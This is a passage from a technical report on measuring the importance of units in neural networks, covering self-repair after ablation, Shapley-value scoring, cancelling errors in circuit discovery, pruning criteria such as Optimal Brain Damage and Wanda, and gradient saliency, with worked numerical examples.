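Later layers can also compensate for an ablated part by changing their own output, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues studied it in 2023 in a 32-layer language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured a layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer when all other layers keep their normal outputs. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can adjust their outputs.

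For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which would be expected to make the total effect larger. McGrath and colleagues therefore ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of the layers after it. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the ablation, and late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less.

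In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the response came almost entirely from MLP blocks, and the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of its variation. The model had been trained without dropout, which rules out the earlier suggestion that dropout causes self-repair.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token.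 On some tokens the model overcompensated, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed.

Some of this compensation comes from removing a later part's opposition to the ablated unit, rather than from another part taking over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure* and found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the compensation, though different neurons did so on different prompts.

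### How much of the repair comes from normalisation

The final normalisation layer also contributes to self-repair, because ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream and normalisation then enlarges what remains. If the layer divides the stream by a scale of *S* in the intact model and *S*′ after the ablation:

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

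Even a small change in scale can matter because it applies to the whole logit. If the head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured the normalisation scale for one head in a small model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. For this reason, they recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale at its value in the intact model.

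Across models, they estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They call the figure a rough indication because the ratio can take extreme values on single tokens, and they had to cap it between 0% and 100%. They also give 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a much smaller role for normalisation with a different kind of intervention. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the signal that separated the answers. The researchers replaced a core neuron's activation on a statement with values between that activation and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. On their scale, the *dose*, +1 is the normal activation, 0 is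 the midpoint and −1 is the activation from the opposite statement.

If later neurons only switched on once the signal was lost, their contributions would stay flat and then jump. Instead, they changed in nearly a straight line:

contribution of a later neuron = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 81 later neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their support for the correct answer grew as the core signal weakened. One of these *counterweights*, in Gemma-2-9B, contributed −2.1 to the correct answers in the intact model and +1.1 when the core neurons took their values from the opposite statements. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair comes from releasing opposition that already exists in the intact model.

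Ahmad and colleagues found that changes in the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. A change of scale also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. But Ahmad and colleagues replaced activations with other values instead of deleting them, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They warn that their bound doesn't apply to deletion, so it doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%.

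The study also claims that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. The evidence is narrower than the claim, because it comes mostly from one true-or-false task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule.

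The dose scale shows that zeroing a neuron can send a strong signal, even when the experimenter meant to remove the neuron's information. Suppose a core neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. For the true statement, 6 is a dose of +1 and 4 is a dose of −1, so zero is a dose of −5. Zeroing therefore sends a "false" signal five times as strong as the normal one. For the false statement, zero is a dose of +5, so zeroing strengthens the correct signal.

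Other experiments suggest that compensation depends on more than the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating blocks of an image model with random disturbances of the same size, and found that compensation depended on what the block had computed. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) erased an internal signal at layer 8 of a language model and found that later layers rebuilt about 99% of it. The study does not determine how much of this recovery the known mechanisms explain.

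Self-repair makes a unit's importance harder to define. If a head makes a large direct contribution and later layers fully compensate for its loss, the intact model uses the head but would perform equally well without it. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. It is a greater problem for ranking components of similar importance, because their order may reflect how well later layers compensate for each one.

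### Scoring units in groups

Testing every group of units would avoid these problems, but the number of groups doubles with each added unit. Even 20 units form more than a million groups. In a layer with 512 units, testing just the pairs takes 130,816 ablations, compared with 512 for testing each unit separately.

*Greedy removal with rescoring* takes less computation. The experimenter deletes the unit with the smallest effect, measures all the remaining units again and repeats. In the first toy network, both units start with an effect of 0. After one is deleted, the other's effect rises to 1, so the experimenter keeps it. Removing half of 512 units this way takes 98,432 measurements, so pruning studies often rely on estimates of the effects. Greedy removal can also miss units that could be deleted together. If two units contribute +3 and −3 to an output, deleting both changes nothing, but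 deleting either one alone changes the output by 3, so the experimenter may keep both.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead average each unit's effect over many partly ablated networks. If *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when only the units in set *S* are active, and *n* is the number of units, the Shapley value of unit *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all sets *S* without *i*, of [*V*(*S* with *i* added) − *V*(*S*)] / (number of such sets with the same size as *S*)

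This gives the same result as averaging over all orders of removal. Ghorbani and Zou chose it because it is the only way to divide up the performance so that a unit that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit's values for two performance measures add up to its value for their sum.

Calculating the value exactly is impossible for large networks, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random removal orders. They stop following an order once performance falls below a threshold, because further removals change little. They also keep sampling only for units not yet clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a network that classifies faces, this second shortcut reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most channels.

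They applied the method to the 17,216 channels of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They describe the removed channels as "zeroed out" but replaced each one with its mean. Removing the 10 channels with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. For the four classes they present, removing the channels with the highest Shapley values for a class harmed recognition of that class more than removing those with the highest single effects.

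That comparison tests how well each score identifies a damaging group, which is what the Shapley value is designed to do. The Shapley value may be less suitable for predicting the effect of deleting one unit from an otherwise intact network. A unit is equally likely to come at any position in a random removal order, so about half of its removals come after most other units are gone. The value therefore depends partly on how the unit behaves in badly damaged networks.

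Ghorbani and Zou also found signs of the redundancy that dropout creates. They trained a second face classifier while dropping half of its channels at random, and its channels had Shapley values closer to zero than those of the first. It tolerated the removal of almost half of its channels, starting with those that had the lowest values. Removing the 30 channels with the highest values could still ruin its performance, so dropout had not made all channels replaceable.

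Another approach searches for a good group directly. The experimenter multiplies each unit's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a *gate*, and uses gradient descent to adjust all the gates together, minimising the loss plus a penalty for each open gate. In the first toy network, with a penalty of 0.1 per open gate, the total is 0.2 with both units kept, 0.1 with one kept, and 1 with neither kept, because the network's whole output of 1 is lost. The search therefore keeps one unit, but which one is arbitrary, so a closed gate doesn't mean that a unit was unimportant.

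In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues apply this kind of optimisation to the connections between a language model's components. They present it as an alternative to slow searches and inaccurate approximations. The method finds a set of connections that work together, instead of scoring each part separately.

### When errors cancel out

A small set of units can reproduce the network's output without computing it the same way. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then pruned the models to find small circuits for individual tasks. The blog post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated their main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match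 the full models' computations.

In 2026, researchers who prune language models warned that cancelling errors could produce such misleading circuits. Suppose four units contribute to an output as follows: A adds 4, B adds 3, C subtracts 3 and D adds 1. The total is 5. A search that keeps A and D and ablates the other two also gets 5, so A and D seem sufficient. The result changes if only one of the other units is ablated:

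| Ablated units outside the kept set | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −3 |
| C | 8 | +3 |
| B and C | 5 | 0 |

B and C each change the output by 3, and the small circuit looks complete only because the search removed them together. Even twenty units outside the circuit form more than a million possible groups, so a large network will probably contain some groups whose units' effects almost cancel. Counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues found could make such groups easier to find, because they already oppose other parts of the model.

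The proposed solution is to ablate only some of the units outside the circuit and to vary which ones. If the circuit is sufficient, its output should stay the same no matter which of these units are ablated. If each unit has an independent 50% chance of being ablated, only one of B and C is ablated in about half of the trials. But if an error appears only when 10 particular units are ablated together, a trial ablates all 10 only once in 1,024 times on average.

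In an *adversarial* test, the researcher chooses the units to keep, and a second optimisation finds which of the others to ablate to maximise the loss. In the example, it would ablate either B or C and produce the error of 3. This takes more computing time because the search for a good circuit contains a search for the worst ablation.

The adversary also needs limits, because if it could choose a different group for every input, it could exploit random noise and make even a correct circuit fail. One solution is to make it choose a single group for a whole batch of inputs. The test can still reject a circuit that would satisfy an engineer. If B and C cancel on every input, an engineer can delete both without harm, but a researcher who leaves them out of an explanation has missed two units that strongly affect the output.

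## Estimating the effect of zeroing with pruning criteria

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 4,224 convolutional channels. Measuring the ablation effect of every channel takes 4,224 passes through the data. Removing half of the channels one at a time, and remeasuring the rest after each removal, takes about 6.7 million passes. Pruning researchers call the measured effect the *oracle score* and look for pruning criteria that give nearly the same ranking with less computation.

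In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) calculated the full oracle for a VGG-16 adapted to recognise 200 species of birds. Many channels had almost no effect on the loss, and removing some of them lowered it slightly. Channels in early layers tended to matter more than those in late layers, but every layer contained channels of both high and low importance. A good criterion therefore has to compare units both within and between layers.

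### Expanding the loss in a gate

Most criteria that use the loss come from the same formula. Suppose a gate like those in the previous section multiplies a unit's activation, with 1 for the intact network and 0 for zeroing. For a single input, the loss is a function *L*(*g*) of the gate's value, and the ablation effect is *L*(0) − *L*(1). A Taylor series predicts a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another. Expanding around *g* = 1 gives:

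effect of zeroing = −slope + ½ × curvature − higher-order terms

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the gate opens, and the curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, both at *g* = 1. The slope equals the unit's activation multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation. For a channel, we add these products over all cells of the grid. One backward pass gives the slopes for every unit.

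The toy network from the start of this report shows what each term contributes. Its output is A + 2B + 1, and its loss is the squared error.

| | A at *x* = 1 | A at *x* = 3 | B at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the intact network | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the curvature | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Estimate from the slope alone | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from slope and curvature | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| Measured effect of zeroing | −1 | 9 | 4 |

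B is inactive at *x* = 1, so all its values there are zero. Averaged over the two inputs, the estimates from the slope alone are −1 for A and 0 for B. The true effects are 4 for A and 2 for B, so the slope ranks the units in the wrong order. Adding the curvature makes the estimates exact, because the squared error is a quadratic function of the gate. In a deeper network or with another loss, omitting the higher-order terms would leave some error.

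### Using the slope

Mozer and Smolensky introduced this kind of gate in 1988, calling it "attentional strength", and used the negative of the slope as their estimate. They found that using the squared error made this estimate unreliable. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it shrinks towards zero as the network learns, however much the network depends on the unit.

Mozer and Smolensky therefore used the absolute error, |target − output|, to calculate relevance, while still training with the squared error. Suppose the toy network's output at *x* = 3 is 5.9 instead of 6. Zeroing A lowers the output by 3, which raises the squared error by 9.6, but the slope predicts a rise of only 0.6. With the absolute error, the predicted and measured rises are both 3. They match because the output is below its target. If the output were 6.1, the slope would predict a fall of 3,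 but the absolute error would rise by 2.8. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this problem because their targets were the highest and lowest possible outputs, so the output could never go past them.

In a test on a network with two hidden units, one unit handled a rule that covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other handled a single exception. Relevance scores based on the absolute error were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Scores based on the squared error were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the exception unit first. The network learned the exception last, so the remaining error was largest there, which inflated the exception unit's score.

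### Using the curvature

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), dropped the slope and kept the curvature. They scored individual weights instead of units, but the expansion is the same:

score of a weight = ½ × curvature of the loss in that weight × weight²

This formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the average slope is zero, and that the loss is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms are small. It also assumes that the effects of deleting several weights add up, which means ignoring the *cross terms* that describe how one weight's effect depends on another's. Without this last assumption, their network of about 2,600 adjustable weights would have required a table of roughly 6.5 million second derivatives, the *Hessian matrix*. Computing only its diagonal takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

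In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the sum of the scores predicted the rise in loss well until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted. Le Cun and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy beyond that point to the neglected cross terms, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to higher-order terms, which matter more for larger weights. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores first still raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

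Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), kept the cross terms and also adjusted the remaining weights after each deletion. They called the method *Optimal Brain Surgeon*. Suppose that changing two weights by *d*₁ and *d*₂ raises the loss by *d*₁² + *d*₁*d*₂ + *d*₂², and that the first weight is 2. Setting it to zero makes *d*₁ equal to −2 and raises the loss by 4 if the other weight stays fixed. Raising the other weight by 1 reduces the damage to 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, the lowest possible value. For any number of weights, the general formula is:

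score of weight *q* = *w*²*q* / (2 × entry *q* on the diagonal of the inverse Hessian)

The Optimal Brain Surgeon score estimates the damage that remains after other weights have compensated, which is different from the effect of zeroing. In the toy network, C can fully replace A, so A's outgoing weight would score zero even though A's ablation effect is 4.

Hassibi and Stork point out that older criteria are special cases of theirs, Optimal Brain Surgeon. Deleting the smallest weights amounts to assuming that every weight has the same curvature and that there are no cross terms. Optimal Brain Damage makes only the second assumption. In the networks they examined, the cross terms were often as large as the diagonal ones. They also trained a nine-weight network from several starting points on *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon chose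 a suitable weight to delete every time. In the example they show, the other two methods deleted weights whose removal could not be corrected by further training.

### Why the average slope vanishes but its spread doesn't

Computing curvature in large networks takes more time and programming effort than computing slopes, so later researchers returned to the slope. They first had to deal with its average being nearly zero in a trained network. Multiplying a unit's activation by a gate is equivalent to multiplying all its outgoing weights by that gate. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate is therefore the sum, over those weights, of each weight times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Training drives the average slope for every weight towards zero, so the average slope for the gate goes to zero too.

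The slopes on individual inputs can be large even when their average is zero. Suppose a classifier gives each of ten similar photographs an 80% probability of showing a bird, and eight of them actually show one. One unit adds 1 to the logit for "bird" on all ten. The slope of the loss with respect to the unit's gate is −0.2 on the eight bird photographs, where a stronger signal would help, and +0.8 on the other two, where it would hurt. The average is (8 × −0.2 + 2 × 0.8) / 10 = 0. But zeroing the unit lowers the predicted probability to about 60% and raises the mean loss by 0.095.

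The spread of the slopes reflects this dependence. Their mean square is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, which is also the curvature of the loss in the gate. Half of this curvature, 0.08, is a fair estimate of the measured 0.095. A unit that adds only 0.1 to the logit also has an average slope of zero, but its mean squared slope is 100 times smaller.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) explains this match by showing that the variance of the slope is the unit's *Fisher information*, a statistical measure of how strongly the predictions depend on a parameter. The Fisher information equals the average curvature if the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability and the predictions match the true frequencies. Squaring slopes can therefore recover much of the information in the curvature without computing a second derivative.

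The 2016 study by Molchanov and colleagues used the absolute value instead of the square. Their *Taylor criterion* for a channel multiplies each cell's activation by its slope, averages the products over the grid, takes the absolute value and then averages over images. If the slopes follow a bell curve around zero, this average is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Taking the absolute value only after averaging over all the images would leave every unit with a score close to zero.

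The 2019 study squared the slope after averaging it over a small batch of images. Averaging over *n* independent images divides the expected square by *n* for every unit, so it needn't change the ranking if the batches are the same size.

The Taylor criterion estimates a slightly different quantity from the oracle used to judge it. The oracle in the 2016 study is the absolute value of the average change in loss, so a unit whose removal raises the loss by 5 on one image and lowers it by 5 on another scores zero. The criterion takes the absolute value for each image before averaging, so it can give the same unit a high score. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the two agree, and their agreement has to be measured.

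### Scores that ignore the loss

Many criteria use neither slopes nor curvature. *Weight magnitude* scores a unit by the size of its weights, for example the mean square of the weights that produce its activation. *Batch-normalisation scale* scores a channel by the factor that the normalisation layer multiplies it by. A channel with a small scale varies little, though its constant output may still be large.

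Activation criteria require running the network on some inputs. A unit can score highly because its activation has a high mean, varies a lot, or is rarely zero. *Wanda* multiplies the absolute value of a weight by the norm of its input activation. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared activations over a sample of inputs.

The two kitchen units from the section on replacement values show how these scores can conflict. Each has an outgoing weight of 2, which is its weight magnitude in the table.

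| Score | A (activations 4, 5, 5, 6) | B (activations 0, 0, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight | 4 | 4 |
| Mean activation | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of zeros (low means important) | 0% | 75% |
| Weight × activation norm (Wanda) | 20.2 | 8 |
| Measured effect of zeroing | 102 | 16 |
| Measured effect of mean ablation | 2 | 12 |

Mean activation, the share of zeros and Wanda all rank A first, as zeroing does. The standard deviation ranks B first, as mean ablation does. Weight magnitude doesn't distinguish between the units. In this network, squaring the Wanda score and dividing by four, the number of inputs, gives exactly the effect of zeroing, because the effect is measured as the squared change in a linear output.

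*Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) describes criteria as combinations of four choices: whether to use weights or activations; whether to take their values, their gradients or the product of the two; how to add up the results; and how to scale the total. Weight magnitude and the Taylor criterion differ mainly in the first two choices. *Composition of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning with a Myopic Oracle* (2020) notes that weight-based criteria assume that smaller weights contribute less to the network. That assumption fails if a small weight receives a very large activation, or if the loss barely depends on the units that a large weight feeds.

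### How closely the criteria match the oracle

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the oracle and several criteria. The table shows these correlations for the VGG-16 adapted to birds and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. "Curvature" is their version of Optimal Brain Damage for channels. The correlations within layers are averages over the layers.

| Criterion | VGG-16, within layers | VGG-16, all layers, raw | VGG-16, all layers, normalised | AlexNet, within layers | AlexNet, all layers, raw |
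|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Share of zeros | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The Taylor criterion ranked VGG-16's channels well within each layer but poorly across the whole network, because its raw values differ in scale from layer to layer and were too high in the first layers. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer fixed this. For example, scores of 30 and 40 in one layer become 0.6 and 0.8, as do scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another. The adjustment helps if the layers are about equally important, but it also removes any real difference in importance between them.

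Even when channels were compared only within a layer, the quality of the Taylor estimate varied. In VGG-16, its correlation with the oracle was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth. Mutual information between a channel's activations and the labels had an average correlation with the oracle of only 0.28, and Morcos and colleagues later found it to be a poor predictor of ablation effects.

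No criterion did best everywhere. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, weight magnitude matched the Taylor criterion within layers, and curvature was clearly better across layers, even after normalisation raised the Taylor figure to 0.55. Activation criteria were almost useless. In the four networks adapted to birds or flowers, weight magnitude never exceeded 0.36, possibly because the size of a weight still largely reflects the original training on ImageNet and so is a poor guide to its importance for the new task. The study doesn't test this explanation.

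In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, the curvature scores took 30 times as long to estimate as the Taylor scores, although they note that a more efficient implementation would take only about 50% longer than the Taylor scores. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, timed similar calculations for all the weights of a small digit classifier on a laptop. First-order scores took 0.09 seconds, scores that included curvature 0.56 seconds, and weight magnitude 0.00006 seconds.

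### Where to put the gate

The 2019 study placed gates directly after batch-normalisation layers and tested three larger classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effect of zeroing, first as an average within layers and then across all layers.

| Criterion | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared slope at a gate | 0.870 / 0.965 | 0.974 / 0.999 | 0.849 / 0.932 |
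| 2016 Taylor criterion | 0.586 / 0.287 | 0.581 / 0.968 | 0.699 / 0.472 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.603 / 0.812 | 0.737 / 0.300 |
| Batch-normalisation scale | 0.405 / 0.807 | 0.438 / 0.257 | 0.471 / 0.597 |

The gated score was best in every column and needed no rescaling between layers. It stayed accurate when Molchanov and colleagues included the channels carried by ResNet-101's skip connections, with a correlation across layers of 0.946.

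A correlation across all layers can be misleading on its own. In VGG-11, the 2016 criterion reached a correlation of 0.968 across layers but only 0.581 within them, so much of its apparent accuracy came from distinguishing important layers from unimportant ones. In DenseNet-201, weight magnitude ranked units reasonably well within layers, but its scores weren't comparable between layers. The within-layer correlation is the relevant one for comparing units in a single layer, while both are relevant for pruning the whole network.

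In ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation depended heavily on the position of the gate. For the first convolution in each residual block, the correlation was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. Across all layers, it was 0.924 with the gate after and 0.295 with the gate before.

A likely reason is that batch normalisation cancels a small change in the gate. During training, it subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a channel takes the values 2 and 6 on two images, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the outputs are −1 and +1. With the gate at one half, the values are 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are still −1 and +1. The slope over the batch is therefore zero even if the network depends heavily on the channel.

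This explanation also fits another result from the study. When the researchers used a separate gradient for each image instead of the batch average, moving the gate before batch normalisation lowered the correlation less, from 0.775 to 0.642. Changing the gate for the whole batch leaves the normalised values unchanged, so the gradients for the individual images sum to zero, but each one needn't be zero.

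The researchers also checked whether their oracle depended on the images used to measure it. Oracle scores from training and test images had a correlation of about 0.96. Switching to test images changed the figures in the comparison by 0.04 on average and didn't change the order of the methods. This is reassuring for ImageNet networks, but it doesn't show that a ranking would hold for a different kind of input.

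### From single scores to many removals

A criterion can accurately predict the effect of removing each unit alone and still select a bad group of units to remove. This is clearest with signed scores, which favour removing units whose individual removal lowers the loss. Suppose a network's output is 1 too high, and three units each add 1 to it. Removing any one of them lowers the squared error from 1 to 0, but removing all three makes the output 2 too low and raises the squared error to 4.

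In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared signed and absolute oracle scores by removing channels from VGG-16 in a fixed order, without retraining. Removing the channels with the smallest absolute effects first preserved accuracy better than starting with those with the lowest signed effects. The signed order starts with the channels that have large negative effects, and the researchers suggest that these large changes add up and destabilise the network.

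The 2019 study found the same problem with Optimal Brain Damage. The method's scores correlated at 0.901 with the oracle in ResNet-18, but the researchers had squared them for that comparison. When they pruned with the signed scores, as the original method prescribes, the results were poor. Real networks aren't exactly at a minimum, so some curvatures are negative, and the method removes the weights or units with negative curvature first.

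Evci tested individual weights in the first layer of a digit classifier. Removing a single weight lowered the loss for about 35% of the 200 weights. Removing two such weights together lowered the loss throughout training, but after roughly 1,000 training steps, removing ten together tended to raise it. When Evci removed 160 weights at once, absolute scores did better than signed ones, and weight magnitude did best. This is a reason not to judge a criterion only by its agreement with the single-unit oracle, since weight magnitude doesn't use the loss at all.

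Weight magnitude doesn't work well for every kind of pruning. When the 2019 study removed whole filters (the sets of weights that produce each channel) from a small network, LeNet3, choosing them by weight magnitude did no better than choosing at random. The two experiments used different networks and images and removed parts of different sizes, so any of these could explain why the results differ.

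The way researchers combine channel scores also affects how well a criterion performs. A skip connection adds channels from different layers together, so those channels have to be removed together to make the network smaller. Researchers usually give the group the lowest score among its channels. In 2022, Persand and colleagues instead added the scores of all the parts that would be removed together and divided the total by their size. They measured how much of the network they could remove without retraining before accuracy fell by 5%. With their scoring method, the sum of absolute weights matched the Taylor criteria in AlexNet, and matched or exceeded them in a ResNet-20 trained on ImageNet. Part of the advantage of gradient criteria in other comparisons may therefore come from how those comparisons score groups.

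Even a perfect oracle for single units might not identify the best group to remove, so the 2019 study compared greedy removal with an exhaustive search. The first layer of LeNet3 has only 16 channels, so it is possible to test every group, even the 12,870 ways to remove eight channels. Over 30 training runs, the exhaustive search did not do much better than greedy removal when few channels were removed. This supports using the greedy oracle as a benchmark for light pruning, but results from a 16-channel layer are weak evidence about heavy pruning in large networks.

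Greedy removal depends on rescoring the remaining units as others are removed. In ResNet-18, both the oracle and the Taylor criterion performed much worse when the researchers calculated the scores only once. In ResNet-101, removing 10,000 of 20,096 units at once gave a final error of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when the researchers removed 100 at a time and rescored in between. Both errors were measured after further training, which repaired much of the damage.

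### Pruning language models

Pruning methods for large language models often score individual weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes three methods: weight magnitude, SparseGPT and Wanda. SparseGPT applies the idea behind Optimal Brain Surgeon one layer at a time, using the inverse Hessian to adjust the remaining weights so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. The paper describes SparseGPT as accurate but computationally demanding, and weight magnitude as performing poorly on large models.

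*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, a pruning method that needs neither gradients nor retraining. The discovery of unusually large activations in language models motivated the method. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of the activation it receives. A weight of 0.1 that receives an activation with a norm of 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.5 that receives an activation with a norm of 2 scores 1. Wanda would therefore delete the second weight first, whereas pruning by magnitude alone would start with the first. Wanda compares weights separately for each receiving neuron, so every neuron keeps its highest-scoring weights.

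*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish language model, reports that Wanda clearly outperforms weight magnitude and is competitive with SparseGPT, while being simpler and faster.

Zeroing a weight changes the receiving neuron's sum by the weight times the activation, so the weight's squared Wanda score is the total squared change in that sum over the sample. Adding the squared scores of a unit's outgoing weights gives the total squared change that zeroing the unit causes in all the sums it feeds. This total is exact for the next layer's sums, but it doesn't show whether the change affects the model's answer.

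### Matching the oracle means matching zeroing

A criterion that correlates highly with the oracle predicts the effect of setting a unit to zero, but that effect may not measure the unit's importance. Zeroing a unit can do damage by creating abnormal activations, and an accurate criterion includes that damage in the unit's score. It also gives a score near zero to a unit whose role other units can take over.

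The expansion can estimate other ablations instead. Replacing an activation *a* with any value *c* changes the loss by approximately:

(*c* − *a*) × slope of the loss in the activation

Setting *c* to zero estimates the effect of zeroing, and setting it to the unit's mean activation estimates the effect of mean ablation. Evci averaged the absolute values of the estimates over inputs, and used the mean for *c* because biases can replace a unit whose output is constant. By that reasoning, the 2016 Taylor criterion can overrate constant units, because it multiplies the slope by the whole activation instead of by the activation's distance from its mean.

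Which criterion looks accurate can depend on the oracle. For the two kitchen units, the standard deviation of the activation has a rank correlation of −1 with the effect of zeroing and +1 with the effect of mean ablation. Researchers who used zeroing as the oracle would reject the standard deviation as a criterion, even though it is higher for the unit whose response to the input matters more.

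## Gradient saliency for hidden units

The derivatives behind the Taylor pruning scores can also help explain a single prediction. A researcher picks an outcome, such as the logit of the predicted class, and calculates its derivative with respect to each unit's activation. Researchers turn these derivatives into importance scores in several ways and often call them all "gradient saliency", although the scores can disagree completely.

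### Three scores from one derivative

In the table below, *a* is a unit's activation on one input, *s* is the slope of the outcome with respect to that activation, and *c* is a replacement value.

| Score | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | *s* | The change in the outcome for each small increase in the activation |
| Gradient times activation | *a* × *s* | The fall in the outcome if the unit is zeroed |
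| Gradient times difference | (*c* − *a*) × *s* | The change in the outcome if *c* replaces *a* |

Gradient times activation is gradient times difference with *c* set to 0 and the sign reversed. A score of +6 therefore predicts that zeroing the unit would lower the outcome by 6.

Suppose a network's output is 5*h* + 3*k*, where *h* and *k* are the activations of two hidden units, and on some input *h* is 0 and *k* is 2. Zeroing *h* changes nothing because it is already 0, while zeroing *k* lowers the output by 6. Gradient times activation gives 0 and 6, which matches these effects exactly because the output is linear. The plain gradients are 5 for *h* and 3 for *k*, which makes *h* look more important, because the gradient for *h* describes what would happen if the unit became active.

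The plain gradient also depends on the arbitrary scale of a unit's activation. If *k* is a ReLU unit, halving its incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weight leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But *k*'s activation falls from 2 to 1 and its gradient rises from 3 to 6. It now ranks above *h* by gradient, although its gradient times activation is still 6.

### When the slope misses the effect

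Even gradient times activation can fail badly if the outcome isn't linear. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − *h*), and *h* is 2. The output equals *h* until *h* reaches 1 and then stays at 1, which is called *saturation*. At *h* = 2 the gradient is 0, so all three scores are 0, but zeroing *h* lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The estimate can also be too large. If the output is ReLU(*h* − 1) and *h* is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1. Gradient times activation predicts that zeroing *h* will lower the output by 1.1, but the output falls by only 0.1.

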